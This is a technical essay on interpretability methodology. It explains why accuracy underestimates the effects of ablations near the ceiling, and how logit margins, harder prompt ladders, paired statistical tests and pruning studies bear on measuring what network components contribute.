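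Evidence that the heads matter specifically for copying is much weaker. Ablating the same five heads also worsened performance on addition by about 0.27 nats, which is 0.139 nats less than the damage to copying. Almost 8 percent of the random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). In a single larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. Part of the damage to copying may therefore be general disruption. Three of the five heads are in the first layer, so they cannot be induction heads, which depend on the output of a head in an earlier layer. Huang makes no claim about what any of the five heads compute.

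The ranking was meaningful only because Huang had first fixed a bug that zeroed numbers after the heads had been mixed. In common software, a programmer intervenes in a network by attaching a small function, called a hook, to one of its modules. The faulty program had its hook on the output of the attention module, and Huang moved it to the input of the output matrix. A graded score does not reveal this mistake, since the wrong hook also produced a complete ranking of 144 heads with plausible effects. Its results differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.067 nats per head, more than twice the average loss from zeroing a random head.

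Huang used only zero ablation, not mean or resample ablation. Zero ablation puts the network in a state that did not occur in training, so some of the measured loss could come from that state rather than from the missing information. The near-ceiling result also rests on one model. DistilGPT2 copied only 90.0 percent of the words correctly, although the other findings held up: the rank correlation was 0.957, ablating the top five heads lowered log-probability by 0.586 nats compared with 0.080 for random heads, and the difference between copying and addition was clear (p = 0.001). Huang reported accuracy only for intact networks, so although the study shows that log-probability ranks heads reliably near the ceiling, it does not show that accuracy would have missed the five most important ones.

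### Whether a graded score is enough

The main argument for stopping at a graded score is that it recovers the lost information without changing the task. Switching to harder prompts may mean studying different components, a risk that rescoring the original prompts avoids. Graded scores also help when other heads compensate for a missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other heads replaced about 70 percent of the lost logits. The remaining loss may not change any answers, but it is usually still visible in the logits.

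If removing a head lowers every margin from 6 to 4, a network that always gives its top answer behaves exactly as before, so the loss arguably matters little to someone who cares about behaviour. It matters more in networks that pick words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots commonly do. In the two-candidate example, the same loss raises the chance of a wrong answer sevenfold, from 0.25 to 1.8 percent. Heimersheim and Nanda accept accuracy for confirming a circuit that a researcher has already found, but recommend continuous scores when searching for one.

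Recent work on circuits shows that a good graded score can coexist with the wrong behaviour. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested a published circuit of 26 heads for IOI in GPT-2 small by replacing the output of the other heads with averages. They scored it with

(margin of the circuit − margin with everything ablated) / (margin of the intact network − margin with everything ablated),

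using average margins, so that 1 means a perfect match. The circuit scored 0.956. It gave the same answer as the intact network on 99.5 percent of the prompts that the network gets right, but on only 15.2 percent of those that it gets wrong. GPT-2 small makes few mistakes on this task (225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts), so they hardly affect the average. Mistakes also tend to have narrow margins that a slight mismatch can reverse. But when Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equally narrow margins, the gap on IOI remained.

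In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to test whether the one with the better KL divergence also gives the intact network's answer more often on new prompts. For circuits from four automated search methods, it gave that answer less often in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs. Logit difference and probability difference produced such reversals too. Geng and colleagues attribute many of the reversals to the ablation, which feeds the circuit signals it would not normally receive. After they restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 selected reversals disappeared.

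The ablation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In one set of comparisons, Geng and colleagues used resample ablation for both the KL score and the test of answers, and the worse circuit still got the better KL score in 4.4 to 7.8 percent of pairs on the four language-model tasks. Some of these reversals may come from using different prompts for the two measurements. Geng and colleagues note that others are to be expected because answers change only at the threshold.

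Neither study shows whether the margin or a count of answers is the better measure for ablations of single components. Both remove everything outside a circuit at once, which disturbs the network far more than removing one head. Both also judge the measures by agreement between answers, and that standard is itself in dispute. Researchers have good reason to prefer the margin when they want to know how much each head contributes, but they need to count answers if they want to predict what the network will answer. Reporting both takes no extra work. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* gives the share of changed answers alongside its logit score, and *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) checks both whether the correct option ranks first and how far its logit moves relative to the average option.

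A more serious limitation is that no score can detect a component that the model doesn't use on the tested prompts. Wu and colleagues traced the most important connections in GPT-2 small for 1,000 individual prompts about subject–verb agreement, such as "The book on the table", which needs a singular verb. The prompts followed several sentence templates, which fell into two groups. The resulting circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups. An experiment with templates from only one group could therefore give the other group's components scores near zero, whether it measured accuracy, margin or KL divergence.

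## Choosing harder or novel prompts

A researcher has to change the prompts to find components that the network uses only on other prompts, or to see when lost logits turn into errors. Before the first ablation, the researcher needs to choose what to change, measure the intact network, calculate how many prompts the experiment needs, and arrange the prompts in levels of difficulty.

### Choosing what to change

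The simplest way to make a prompt harder is to increase a difficulty the task already has. Copying gets harder if the list has forty words instead of four, or if an irrelevant list comes between the original and its repetition. The rule stays the same, so these prompts suit experiments that rank components by how much they contribute.

Sorting has several difficulties of this kind. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small two-layer transformers to sort lists of different whole numbers, usually 16 at a time. A researcher can lengthen the lists or use numbers that lie closer together. In a related task, finding the smallest number in a list, repeated competitors add another difficulty. An attention head weights each position in proportion to the exponential of a score. If the smallest number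 has score a, and each of n copies of the second-smallest has score b, the smallest gets more weight than all the copies together only if

a − b > ln n.

Going from one copy to eight raises the required gap by about 2.1. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that this is why duplicates are difficult.

Making a list longer can also make the gaps between its numbers smaller. If the numbers come from the range 1 to 256, on average one in 16 neighbouring pairs in a sorted list of 16 differs by exactly 1. In a list of 64, it is one in four. More errors on longer lists could therefore come from the length or from the smaller gaps. To separate the two, a researcher can keep the lists at 16 numbers and draw them from a narrower range. Small gaps alone can cause failure, as in some networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained, which had perfect measured accuracy on random lists but could not sort consecutive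 numbers, even in short lists.

Another approach is to keep the difficulty the same and change the surface content. In the copying task, "quartz lantern violin meadow . quartz lantern violin" uses words absent from the original prompts. Such prompts can show whether a head helps copy any word or only particular ones. A new template changes the text around the words, as in "Ann read river, chair, music, stone. Ben read river, chair, music,". If a head matters for the original prompts but not for this one, it may depend on the full stop or on fixed positions.

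The last option is to write prompts on which two candidate rules give different answers. After "river chair music stone . river chair music", a network can predict "stone" by copying the word that followed the earlier "music" or by copying the word before the full stop. If the prompt ends one word sooner, after the second "chair", copying the word that followed the earlier "chair" gives "music", while copying the word before the full stop still gives "stone".

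Li and colleagues built a set like this for 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or met neither condition. A network could therefore reach perfect accuracy by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The test strings, such as "())(()", had equal numbers of each bracket but were not properly nested. One group of networks accepted almost all of these strings, consistent with counting, and another mostly rejected them. A third group accepted the strings that began with an opening bracket, although these networks did not use that shortcut on familiar strings. Prompts of this kind can reveal a rule that the researcher had not considered.

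Harder or novel prompts need care in an ablation experiment. A network following the nesting rule would reject all 1,000 test strings, so an ablation that made a network reject everything would raise its score to 100 percent. Adding properly nested strings would expose this. Intact networks also tend to follow one rule almost completely, which puts the baseline near 0 or 100 percent, so the difference between the logits of the two rules' answers is a better measure than accuracy.

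### Placing the baseline

The next step is to run the intact network on the new prompts and record its margins. Suppose a harder set in the constructed example has a mean margin of 2 logits instead of 6, with the same standard deviation of 1.5. If the first three ablations again remove 0, 1 and 2 logits, accuracy is about 91, 75 and 50 percent, or about 18, 50 and 100 expected errors on 200 prompts. A real network may use different components on harder prompts, so the same ablations may remove different amounts.

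The harder set also corrects the ranking of the fourth ablation, whose losses averaged only 1 logit but varied widely between prompts. Accuracy after this ablation is 66 percent on the harder set, so it now ranks as less damaging than the 2-logit ablation rather than more. It still appears worse than a uniform loss of 1 logit, which leaves accuracy at 75 percent.

Part of that remaining difference comes from the baseline. When most answers are correct, random shifts in the margins turn more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. An ablation that shifts the margins randomly, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, lowers accuracy on the harder set from 91 to 79 percent. If the baseline is 50 percent and the margins are spread symmetrically around zero, the same shifts change equal numbers of answers in each direction, so accuracy stays at 50 percent.

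However, a baseline of 50 percent leaves less room to measure large losses. From there, the 1-logit and 2-logit ablations reduce accuracy to 25 and 9 percent, and more severe ablations soon reach the floor. For a researcher who expects losses between 0 and 2 logits, a mean margin of 1 would work better, because losses of 0, 1 and 2 logits then give accuracies of 75, 50 and 25 percent. Accuracy should be near 50 percent at the middle of the expected range of losses, so the baseline should usually be somewhat higher.

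Guessing raises the best baseline further. Suppose a network either solves a multiple-choice question or picks one of the options at random. With a chance level of c, its accuracy is

p = c + (1 − c)Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the share of questions it solves, written as the area under the normal curve below z. Some correct answers are now lucky guesses, which add noise without adding information. If margins are normal and the loss is small, the most informative baseline is about 71 percent with four options and 84 percent with two. In the copying task, the network chooses among its whole vocabulary, so the chance level is close to zero.

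Selecting hard prompts from a large pool of ordinary ones by their small margins distorts the contributions that the experiment is meant to measure. In the constructed example, about 1 percent of the validation prompts have margins below 2.5 and could be selected this way. Suppose a head contributes 1 logit to the margin on average, with a standard deviation of 0.75, and the rest of the margin varies independently. The head then accounts for a quarter of the variance in the margin. A prompt with a margin of 2 is 4 logits below average, and on average a quarter of that shortfall, 1 logit, comes from this head. The head's expected contribution on such prompts is therefore zero, and ablating it appears to do nothing. It is safer to define difficulty by a property of the prompt, such as the length of the list, and to keep all the prompts with that property, including those that the network gets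 wrong.

### Calculating the number of prompts

If margins are normally distributed, the baseline accuracy is p = Φ(z), where z is the mean margin divided by the standard deviation. When an ablation lowers every margin by a small fraction δ of a standard deviation, accuracy falls by about φ(z)δ, where φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p). Dividing the squared effect by this variance, and leaving out δ², gives the information per prompt:

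information = φ(z)² / (p(1 − p)).

The required number of prompts is inversely proportional to this quantity. The middle column below compares each baseline with one of 50 percent.

| Baseline accuracy | Prompts needed, normal margins | Prompts needed, logistic margins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 8.9 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 56 | 250 |
| 99.997% | about 1,100 | about 7,900 |

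A loss of a tenth of a standard deviation lowers a 50 percent baseline by 4 percentage points. For that drop to equal two standard errors, the experiment needs about 630 prompts. For the same loss, it needs about 1,200 prompts at a baseline of 90 percent and about 35,000 at 99.9 percent.

These figures assume independent prompts, a precisely known baseline, and a small loss that is the same on every prompt. They also assume that harder prompts change only the mean margin and not its spread. Logistic margins have heavier tails than normal ones, and the last column shows that their penalty for a high baseline is several times larger near the ceiling. Between 50 and 75 percent, the penalty is small for both distributions. The table is therefore a better guide to which baselines to avoid than to the exact number of prompts needed.

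The logistic version comes from item response theory, which designers of educational tests use to choose questions. In Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, the probability of a correct answer depends on a model's ability θ, a question's difficulty b and its discrimination a, which describes how sharply success rises with ability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

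The information from one question is a²p(1 − p), where a is the question's discrimination and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. It is highest when the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, so that p is one half. Hofmann and colleagues estimated difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 language models, then tested partly trained models with whichever question was most informative at the current estimate of ability.

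This approach reduced saturation, the benchmark equivalent of a ceiling effect. Hofmann and colleagues measured how consistently a model's score rose during training, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when every later version scores higher. With ten questions per benchmark, the correlation was 0.76 for their method and 0.48 for another method of choosing questions. The most informative questions were very easy early in training and very hard late in training. Ablation usually weakens a network, so the best prompts for measuring severe damage are easier than the best ones for measuring slight damage.

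### Building a ladder of difficulty

Because no single prompt set is best for every ablation, a researcher can build a ladder of several sets that differ in one property and cover a range of baselines. For copying, the sets might contain lists of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 words, with the same vocabulary and template. The table below shows a ladder for the constructed example, with a standard deviation of 1.5 at every level.

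| Mean margin of intact network | Intact accuracy | After losing 1 logit | After losing 2 logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.997% | 99.96% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 97.7% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 74.8% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.2% | 9.1% |

Here, removing 2 logits has the same effect as moving down one row. A researcher can therefore describe damage as an equivalent increase in difficulty, for example by reporting that the ablated network copies lists of 16 words about as well as the intact one copies lists of 32. Measured by accuracy, the 2-logit ablation appears to do a hundred times more damage at a mean margin of 2 than at 6, even though it is equivalent to one row of difficulty at every level. If a real component's effect is not constant on this difficulty scale, its contribution probably varies with difficulty.

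The researcher should fix the levels using only the intact network's results, and write them down before running any ablation. Otherwise the researcher may report whichever level shows the largest drop. With five levels and no real effect, there is about a 23 percent chance that at least one passes a 5 percent significance test. It also helps to split the prompts at every level into two parts, choose the important components on one part and test them on the other, as Huang did with the copying prompts. All variants of a template should go in the same part because they are not independent.

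Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, describe ways to combine results from several benchmarks that would also work for the levels of a ladder. Pooling all the prompts is most sensitive when the damage affects every level. If the damage affects only one, it is better to use the level with the strongest evidence of a drop, and to correct for having picked it by simulating how strong that evidence would be by chance. The choice of method also belongs in the plan, because trying several and reporting the best result raises the risk of a false alarm.

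### Comparing answers to the same prompts

A researcher should give the intact and the ablated network the same prompts and compare their answers one by one. Suppose the intact network answers 150 of 200 prompts correctly and the ablated one 142. Treated as independent samples, these scores differ by only 0.9 standard errors. Suppose also that 14 answers changed from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, while the other 180 outcomes stayed the same. Much of the uncertainty in the two separate scores comes from the choice of prompts, which is the same for both networks.

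McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. Let b be the number of answers that changed from right to wrong and c the number that changed from wrong to right. If the ablation has no effect on accuracy, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

which is 8/√20, or about 1.8, in this example. For a test that looks only for damage, this gives a p-value of 0.037. The exact calculation gives the probability of at least 14 heads in 20 tosses, which is 0.058.

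The two versions fall on opposite sides of the usual 5 percent threshold, and statisticians disagree about which to use. Kübler and colleagues recommend the exact version, which never exceeds its stated rate of false alarms. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against it because it is so cautious that it misses real effects. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.039 in the example. Across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, the mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded the 5 percent limit, while the exact test's averaged only 2 percent. Kübler and colleagues worked with more than 20,000 questions, where the difference matters less. For an ablation on a few hundred prompts, the mid-p version seems the better choice.

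Testing many components requires a stricter threshold. If a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the 5 percent level, about seven will pass by chance even if none has any effect. Dividing the threshold by 144 prevents this, but a head then needs at least 12 changed answers, all from right to wrong, to pass the exact test. The 2-logit ablation would change fewer than one of 200 answers on the constructed validation prompts, compared with about 82 of 200 on the harder set.

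The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Kübler and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a second time with identical settings, and 1.3 percent of its answers changed between right and wrong because of tiny rounding differences. Using other hardware or software changed 2.4 to 2.8 percent, with no significant loss of accuracy. One compressed version changed 8.7 percent of the answers without losing accuracy, while another changed 9.0 percent and lost 0.8 points, a significant drop. A researcher should therefore run the intact and ablated networks on the same machine with the same settings, and run the intact one twice to see how many answers change without ablation.

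McNemar's test uses only the answers that change, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing prompts whose answers are unlikely to change. To find them, they ran the Llama model ten times, with some randomness in word choice, on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions. Removing the 5,604 questions that had the same outcome every time almost halved the set but kept 86 to 89 percent of the changes that two compressed versions of the model caused. This filtering saves time when the only question is whether accuracy has fallen. It is less suitable for estimating contributions because it favors prompts with small margins, which brings back the distortion described above.

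The margin keeps its advantage over accuracy even when answers are paired. In the earlier example, the margin could reveal an average loss of 0.1 logits with 100 prompts, while accuracy with paired answers would need about 650, even at an ideal baseline of 50 percent. For graded scores, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two networks' scores on randomly chosen prompts and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed.

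### Prompt sets that fail

Unfamiliar prompts can be just as easy as the original ones. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small on the IOI task of choosing between two names. On the original prompts, the correct name always had the higher logit, with an average lead of 3.73. The average lead was 3.47 with new places and objects and 3.22 with a reworded sentence. Prompts with new names were slightly easier, with an average lead of 3.83, and the correct name again had the higher logit every time. These prompts can test whether a circuit works on new material, but accuracy on them would be almost as insensitive to gradual damage as accuracy on the originals.

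If a prompt set is too hard, even the intact network scores near the floor, and some of its errors may come from faulty prompts. Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination questions, on which better models did little better than weaker ones, had the wrong answer marked as correct. A researcher should read the prompts at the easiest levels that the intact network fails, because those errors are the most suspicious.

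Prompts can be harder for reasons unrelated to the circuit. Munigety also tried rare names such as Beatrice and Bartholomew, which GPT-2 splits into two or three tokens. The network then has to assemble a name from pieces as well as choose between names, so measurements at a single position capture only part of the process. The new names in the main test, such as Anna and Mark, were single tokens. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking every new word with the network's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

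Harder prompts may fail to test the component of interest, even when the difficulty is part of the task. Gatmiry and colleagues trained sorting networks, some of which used their first attention layer mainly for small gaps between numbers and their second mainly for large ones. Without the second layer, these networks could no longer sort random lists, but many still had 100 percent accuracy wherever the next number was exactly one higher. If researchers made the prompts harder by shrinking the gaps, the second layer would therefore look less important at each level.

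## What ablations showed on prompts outside the training distribution

Li and colleagues ran similar ablations on familiar and out-of-distribution inputs in two groups of small transformers. In the question-forming networks, ablating the candidate heads had almost no effect on either kind of sentence. In the networks that classify strings of brackets, removing the attention patterns barely affected answers on familiar strings but changed many on unfamiliar ones.

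### Flattened attention in bracket classifiers

The 270 bracket classifiers had one to three layers with two or four heads in each, and all reached at least 99 percent accuracy on the validation strings. Li and colleagues flattened the attention in every head at once, so that each position gave equal weight to all the positions it could attend to, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Validation accuracy fell by only 0.6 percent on average.

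The effect was much larger in many networks on the out-of-distribution strings, and it went in both directions. These strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. The score is the share of them that a network rejects, so a network that checks nesting scores 100 percent and one that only counts brackets scores 0 percent. The score therefore measures which rule a network follows rather than how well it handles difficult strings. These strings aren't hard for a network that counts, which may accept all of them by a wide margin.

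One likely reason for the difference is that a network with flattened attention can still count. When the last position gives every bracket the same weight, it receives an average that depends only on how many brackets of each kind there are. This average is enough to classify all the familiar strings, because those the network should reject have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The out-of-distribution strings always have equal numbers, so a network that follows the nesting rule also needs information about the order. It could in principle work out the order with flattened attention, but flattening removes any particular attention pattern it had learned to rely on. Li and colleagues suggest a different explanation, which the accuracy scores also fit: the networks may have backup components that work on familiar strings but become unreliable on others.

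Across the networks, changes in validation accuracy and changes in the out-of-distribution score correlated at only 0.24. Li and colleagues conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. That conclusion is reasonable, but the ceiling probably accounts for part of the low correlation. If most networks lose only a few strings out of 1,000, chance differences between strings can make up much of the variation. Validation accuracy also started so high that it had little room to rise, while the out-of-distribution score could rise or fall. Comparing changes in logits would better test whether the damage on the two sets is related.

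Whether scores rose or fell depended on what the heads attended to. In some networks, a head attended mainly to violations, which are positions where the string so far has more closing than opening brackets. The third bracket of "())(()" is a violation. Flattening attention lowered the scores of networks with these heads, as one would expect if the heads help to check nesting.

Other networks had sign-matching heads, which attend to violations if the string ends with too many closing brackets and to the remaining positions if it doesn't. Flattening the attention of these networks raised their score, meaning they followed the nesting rule more closely. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions, and substituting average attention patterns gave the same result as flattening. Yet networks with either type of head usually followed the nesting rule. Among the two- and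 three-layer networks that had such a head on familiar strings, 96 percent rejected more than half of the out-of-distribution strings. Someone who looked only at the attention patterns would have predicted the rule correctly but probably misjudged what sign-matching heads contribute to it.

A rise in this score could also mean that the damaged networks had started to reject everything. The validation results make that unlikely, because half of the validation strings are properly nested and the networks still classified almost all of them correctly. A smaller shift towards rejection is still possible, and it would raise the score without affecting validation accuracy if the margins are wide for properly nested strings and narrow for the unfamiliar ones.

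The result for sign-matching heads also depends on how one identifies them. Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on the out-of-distribution strings, where a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations. When they instead sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to lower the score for both types. A researcher who labelled the heads using only validation data would therefore have missed the reversal.

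Components with no visible role on familiar inputs may still determine the answer on unfamiliar ones. The 18 networks that judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket were all one-layer networks trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights. Many other one-layer networks passed through a similar phase during training. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the 18 networks kept a circuit from this phase and learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, ablating that circuit would not change validation accuracy but would change about half of the answers on the unfamiliar strings.

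### The question-forming networks

Unfamiliar inputs do not always expose a hidden effect. In the 59 question-forming networks, substituting average attention patterns raised the out-of-distribution score by 0.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −0.4 to 0.9), and flattening the attention lowered it by 0.7 points (−2.0 to 0.4). As with the brackets, networks with the candidate heads were more likely to follow the rule based on sentence structure, even though removing those heads' attention patterns hardly changed the score.

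Two differences from the bracket experiment make this result weaker than it looks. First, Li and colleagues ablated only the candidate heads in the question-forming networks, while in the bracket classifiers they flattened every head. Second, the score is the average probability that a network gives to the main clause's auxiliary at the start of the question. Most networks strongly favour either that auxiliary or the other one, and a moderate drop in logits barely changes a probability near 0 or 100 percent. Measuring the difference between the two auxiliaries' logits would show whether the heads contribute something the networks can do without.

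### Sorting networks with a layer to spare

Gatmiry and colleagues removed whole attention layers from their two-layer sorting networks, which had one head per layer. The networks had the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Before the removal, all the networks compared sorted random lists of 16 numbers perfectly. None could sort a list without the first attention layer. When the second was removed instead, some still sorted every list correctly, others sorted almost none, and hardly any fell in between.

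Even when intact, networks that needed only the first attention layer (single-stage networks) failed on lists longer than 16 and on lists of consecutive numbers, while networks that needed both layers (two-stage networks) sorted both kinds almost perfectly. The ablation on familiar lists had therefore revealed a difference between networks that intact accuracy on those lists could not show. In single-stage networks, the second layer hardly ever attended to the number that the network was about to output. This supports the view that these networks made little use of the second layer, and that their perfect score after ablation did not hide a large loss of margin.

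Gatmiry and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights to test whether the type of solution can be controlled. When the starting weights were the same size in both layers, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. All 100 did when the second layer's starting weights were 30 percent larger, and none did when the first layer's were 20 percent larger. Most of these networks also succeeded or failed on longer lists as expected. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across random starts, although changing the starting weights could also have affected performance on long lists in some other way.

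The link between needing the second layer and sorting long lists does not always hold. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave a set of networks two heads per layer, none needed the second layer, yet all sorted long lists. Training on longer lists also helped. On fully consecutive lists, single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 predicted the next number correctly 89 percent of the time, and those trained on lists of 64 did so every time. If errors were independent, a network with 89 percent accuracy per number would get all 31 steps between the numbers of a 32-number list right only about 3 percent of the time.

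The pattern reversed for the related task of finding the smallest number in a list. Networks that used both attention layers did worse on longer lists than networks that used one. Those using both failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is rare in lists of 16 but common in long ones, while those using one had more trouble with duplicates. Whether a component helps on longer lists therefore depends on which kinds of input become more common as lists grow, and can't be inferred from whether the network needs it on familiar inputs.

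### Hard inputs that do not need the component

When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer from two-stage networks, most still handled gaps of 1 between neighbouring numbers perfectly, but a minority did not. Even networks of the same type therefore differ in how the task is split between their layers.

Consecutive numbers, which single-stage networks fail on, would therefore be a poor test of the second layer in most two-stage networks. The average gap in a random list of K numbers between 1 and N is (N + 1)/(K + 1), which is about 15 for 16 numbers up to 256. In a list of all 256 numbers, every gap is 1. If the results for small gaps carry over to lists of that length, removing the second layer would ruin performance on ordinary lists of 16 but not affect it on the full list of 256.

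Lists with a single large gap are difficult in a different way. Gatmiry and colleagues found that every network handled such gaps up to some size and then failed abruptly. The limit was lower for networks trained on longer lists, because their training data contained fewer large gaps. Two-stage networks could usually handle larger gaps than single-stage networks with the same training length. A researcher studying the second layer would therefore learn more from gaps just below this limit than from consecutive numbers.

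The second layer can influence the answer even at a gap of 1. In another experiment, on 23 two-stage networks, Gatmiry and colleagues forced this layer to attend to a number of their choice, and the network then output that number almost every time, whatever the gap. Removing the layer takes away a contribution that agrees with the rest of the network, whereas forcing it to attend to the wrong number adds one that disagrees. The networks in this experiment sorted lists of 32 numbers from a range of 512, so the comparison with the removal results is only approximate.

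### Pruned networks on corrupted images

Researchers who compress networks by pruning (deleting weights or larger parts) had noticed a similar problem years earlier. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) pruned image classifiers in several rounds, retraining after each. They defined a network's prune potential as the largest share of its weights they could delete while keeping the error rate within half a percentage point of the original's. They measured it on clean test images and on images with corruptions such as noise, blur or fog.

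| Network and what was pruned | Prune potential, clean images | Prune potential, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, single weights | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16, single weights | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8, single weights | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| WRN16-8, whole filters | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet18, single weights | 85.8% | 63.6% |
| ResNet18, whole filters | 13.7% | 13.5% |

The second and third rows are the clearest example. On clean images, VGG16 and WRN16-8 could both lose 98 percent of their weights, so they seemed equally redundant. On corrupted images, that share fell by 17 percentage points for VGG16 and by only 2 for WRN16-8. These drops are averages, and the effect varied widely between corruptions. In ResNet20, JPEG compression left the prune potential close to its value on clean images, while some kinds of noise reduced it almost to zero.

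If noise brings the intact network's margins closer to zero, the same small disturbance will change more answers, so these results do not show that the deleted weights had a special role in recognizing noisy images. Retraining also matters, because it repaired the pruned networks using only clean images. When Liebenwein and colleagues included nine types of corruption in training and retraining, the networks regained much of the lost prune potential. On some of the corruptions kept out of training, prune potential could still be much lower than on clean images. An ablation without retraining avoids this complication, because only the computation within that run can adapt to the missing component.

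### Pruned language models on harder tasks

Studies of language models conflict on whether pruning does more damage to performance on harder tasks. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) argues that deleting a pre-trained model's smallest weights does lasting damage to its performance on difficult tasks. It varied difficulty within one task by giving models less data for fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to the task. This makes the task harder to learn, which is not the same as making individual questions harder to answer.

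*How to Prune Your Language Model* (2023) disputes similar claims from the "Sparsity May Cry" benchmark. It reports that a more careful pruning procedure removed 80 to 90 percent of the weights while largely preserving accuracy on the two tasks identified as hardest in the benchmark. The original pruning method had therefore caused at least part of the earlier collapse on those tasks. In an ablation experiment, a poor choice of replacement value could similarly exaggerate the damage on hard prompts.

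Average accuracy can also hide damage concentrated in certain examples. *As easy as PIE* (2025) studies the examples on which pruned and unpruned models disagree. When BERT, an early language model, judged whether one sentence follows from another, pruning 20 to 50 percent of its weights reduced average accuracy only slightly but reduced accuracy on these examples much more. Part of this difference is inevitable because the examples were chosen for their changed answers. But unpruned models also did worse on them, which is more informative because it suggests that many had small margins before pruning.

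The contrast between easy and hard tasks is larger in models that write out long chains of reasoning. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from the open model Qwen3-8B. Its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU declined gradually. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its score collapsed after they removed one layer and was close to zero after they removed a tenth of the layers. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 worked examples did not restore the original performance.

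The result for a single layer is less certain than this comparison suggests. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues limited how many tokens the model could use for reasoning and averaged three runs. With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still improved when it had more tokens, and it scored close to or slightly above the intact model on a set of graduate-level science questions. Its performance collapsed when they removed two or three layers. A smaller model, s1.1-7B, performed much worse with just one layer removed.

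Long answers can magnify slight damage even if no component is specialised for difficult mathematics. Suppose an ablation causes one fatal error per 2,000 tokens on average. A ten-token answer would be free of fatal errors 99.5 percent of the time, but a 4,000-token chain only about 14 percent of the time. Models can sometimes correct their mistakes, so the decline may be less steep. The pruned models that Wang and colleagues studied often got stuck in loops instead, checking the same step repeatedly.

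*Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) also reports much larger losses on harder problems. A pruned reasoning model's accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 3.1 on the harder MATH-500 and by 14.0 on AIME problems. Although the loss on GSM8K was small, the model's average reasoning on that set doubled in length, from 386 to 799 tokens, so the pruning had changed its behaviour considerably. On AIME, the share of answers that hit the length limit rose by 13.1 points, so some of the 14-point loss may come from answers that were cut off rather than from wrong reasoning.

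### New words and a new sentence frame

Munigety measured the effects of the same ablations in GPT-2 small on original and altered prompts for the IOI task, in which the model chooses between two names. The ablated components were features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a layer's internal vectors into directions that can be removed separately. Munigety trained the autoencoder on 2,000 of the original prompts and selected features that were active mainly when one particular name, such as "Mary", was the right answer. Each ablation subtracted a feature's contribution in layer 9 at the last position of the prompt.

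On the original prompts, accuracy was nearly useless for comparing ablations of different sizes. Removing the most selective feature lowered it from 100 to 98.4 percent, equivalent to one error in 64 prompts, and removing 15 features also left it at 98.4 percent. The right name's average lead over the other name shrank from 3.71 logits to 3.60 after the first removal and 3.33 after all 15. This average understates the effect of removing a single feature, because each feature matters mainly for its own name.

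On original prompts where the feature's own name was the answer, ablating one feature caused an average loss of 0.89 logits. When Munigety replaced the places and objects with words absent from the original prompts, the loss was 0.79. Other measurements on original prompts gave averages of about 0.65 logits, so a difference of 0.10 is well within the variation between experiments. The network still had to choose between two names in the same sentence structure, and its confidence was only slightly lower on the new prompts.

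A new sentence frame changed the results more, and it made the features look less important. Munigety changed the wording from "When Mary and John went to" and "John gave a book to" to "After Mary and John arrived at" and "it was John who handed a book to". The average damage from an ablation fell to 0.42 logits. For the "Sid" feature it fell from 0.85 to 0.08, but for "Mary" only from 0.92 to 0.74. All the features still responded strongly to their names in the new sentences, so measuring their activity alone would not have revealed the change.

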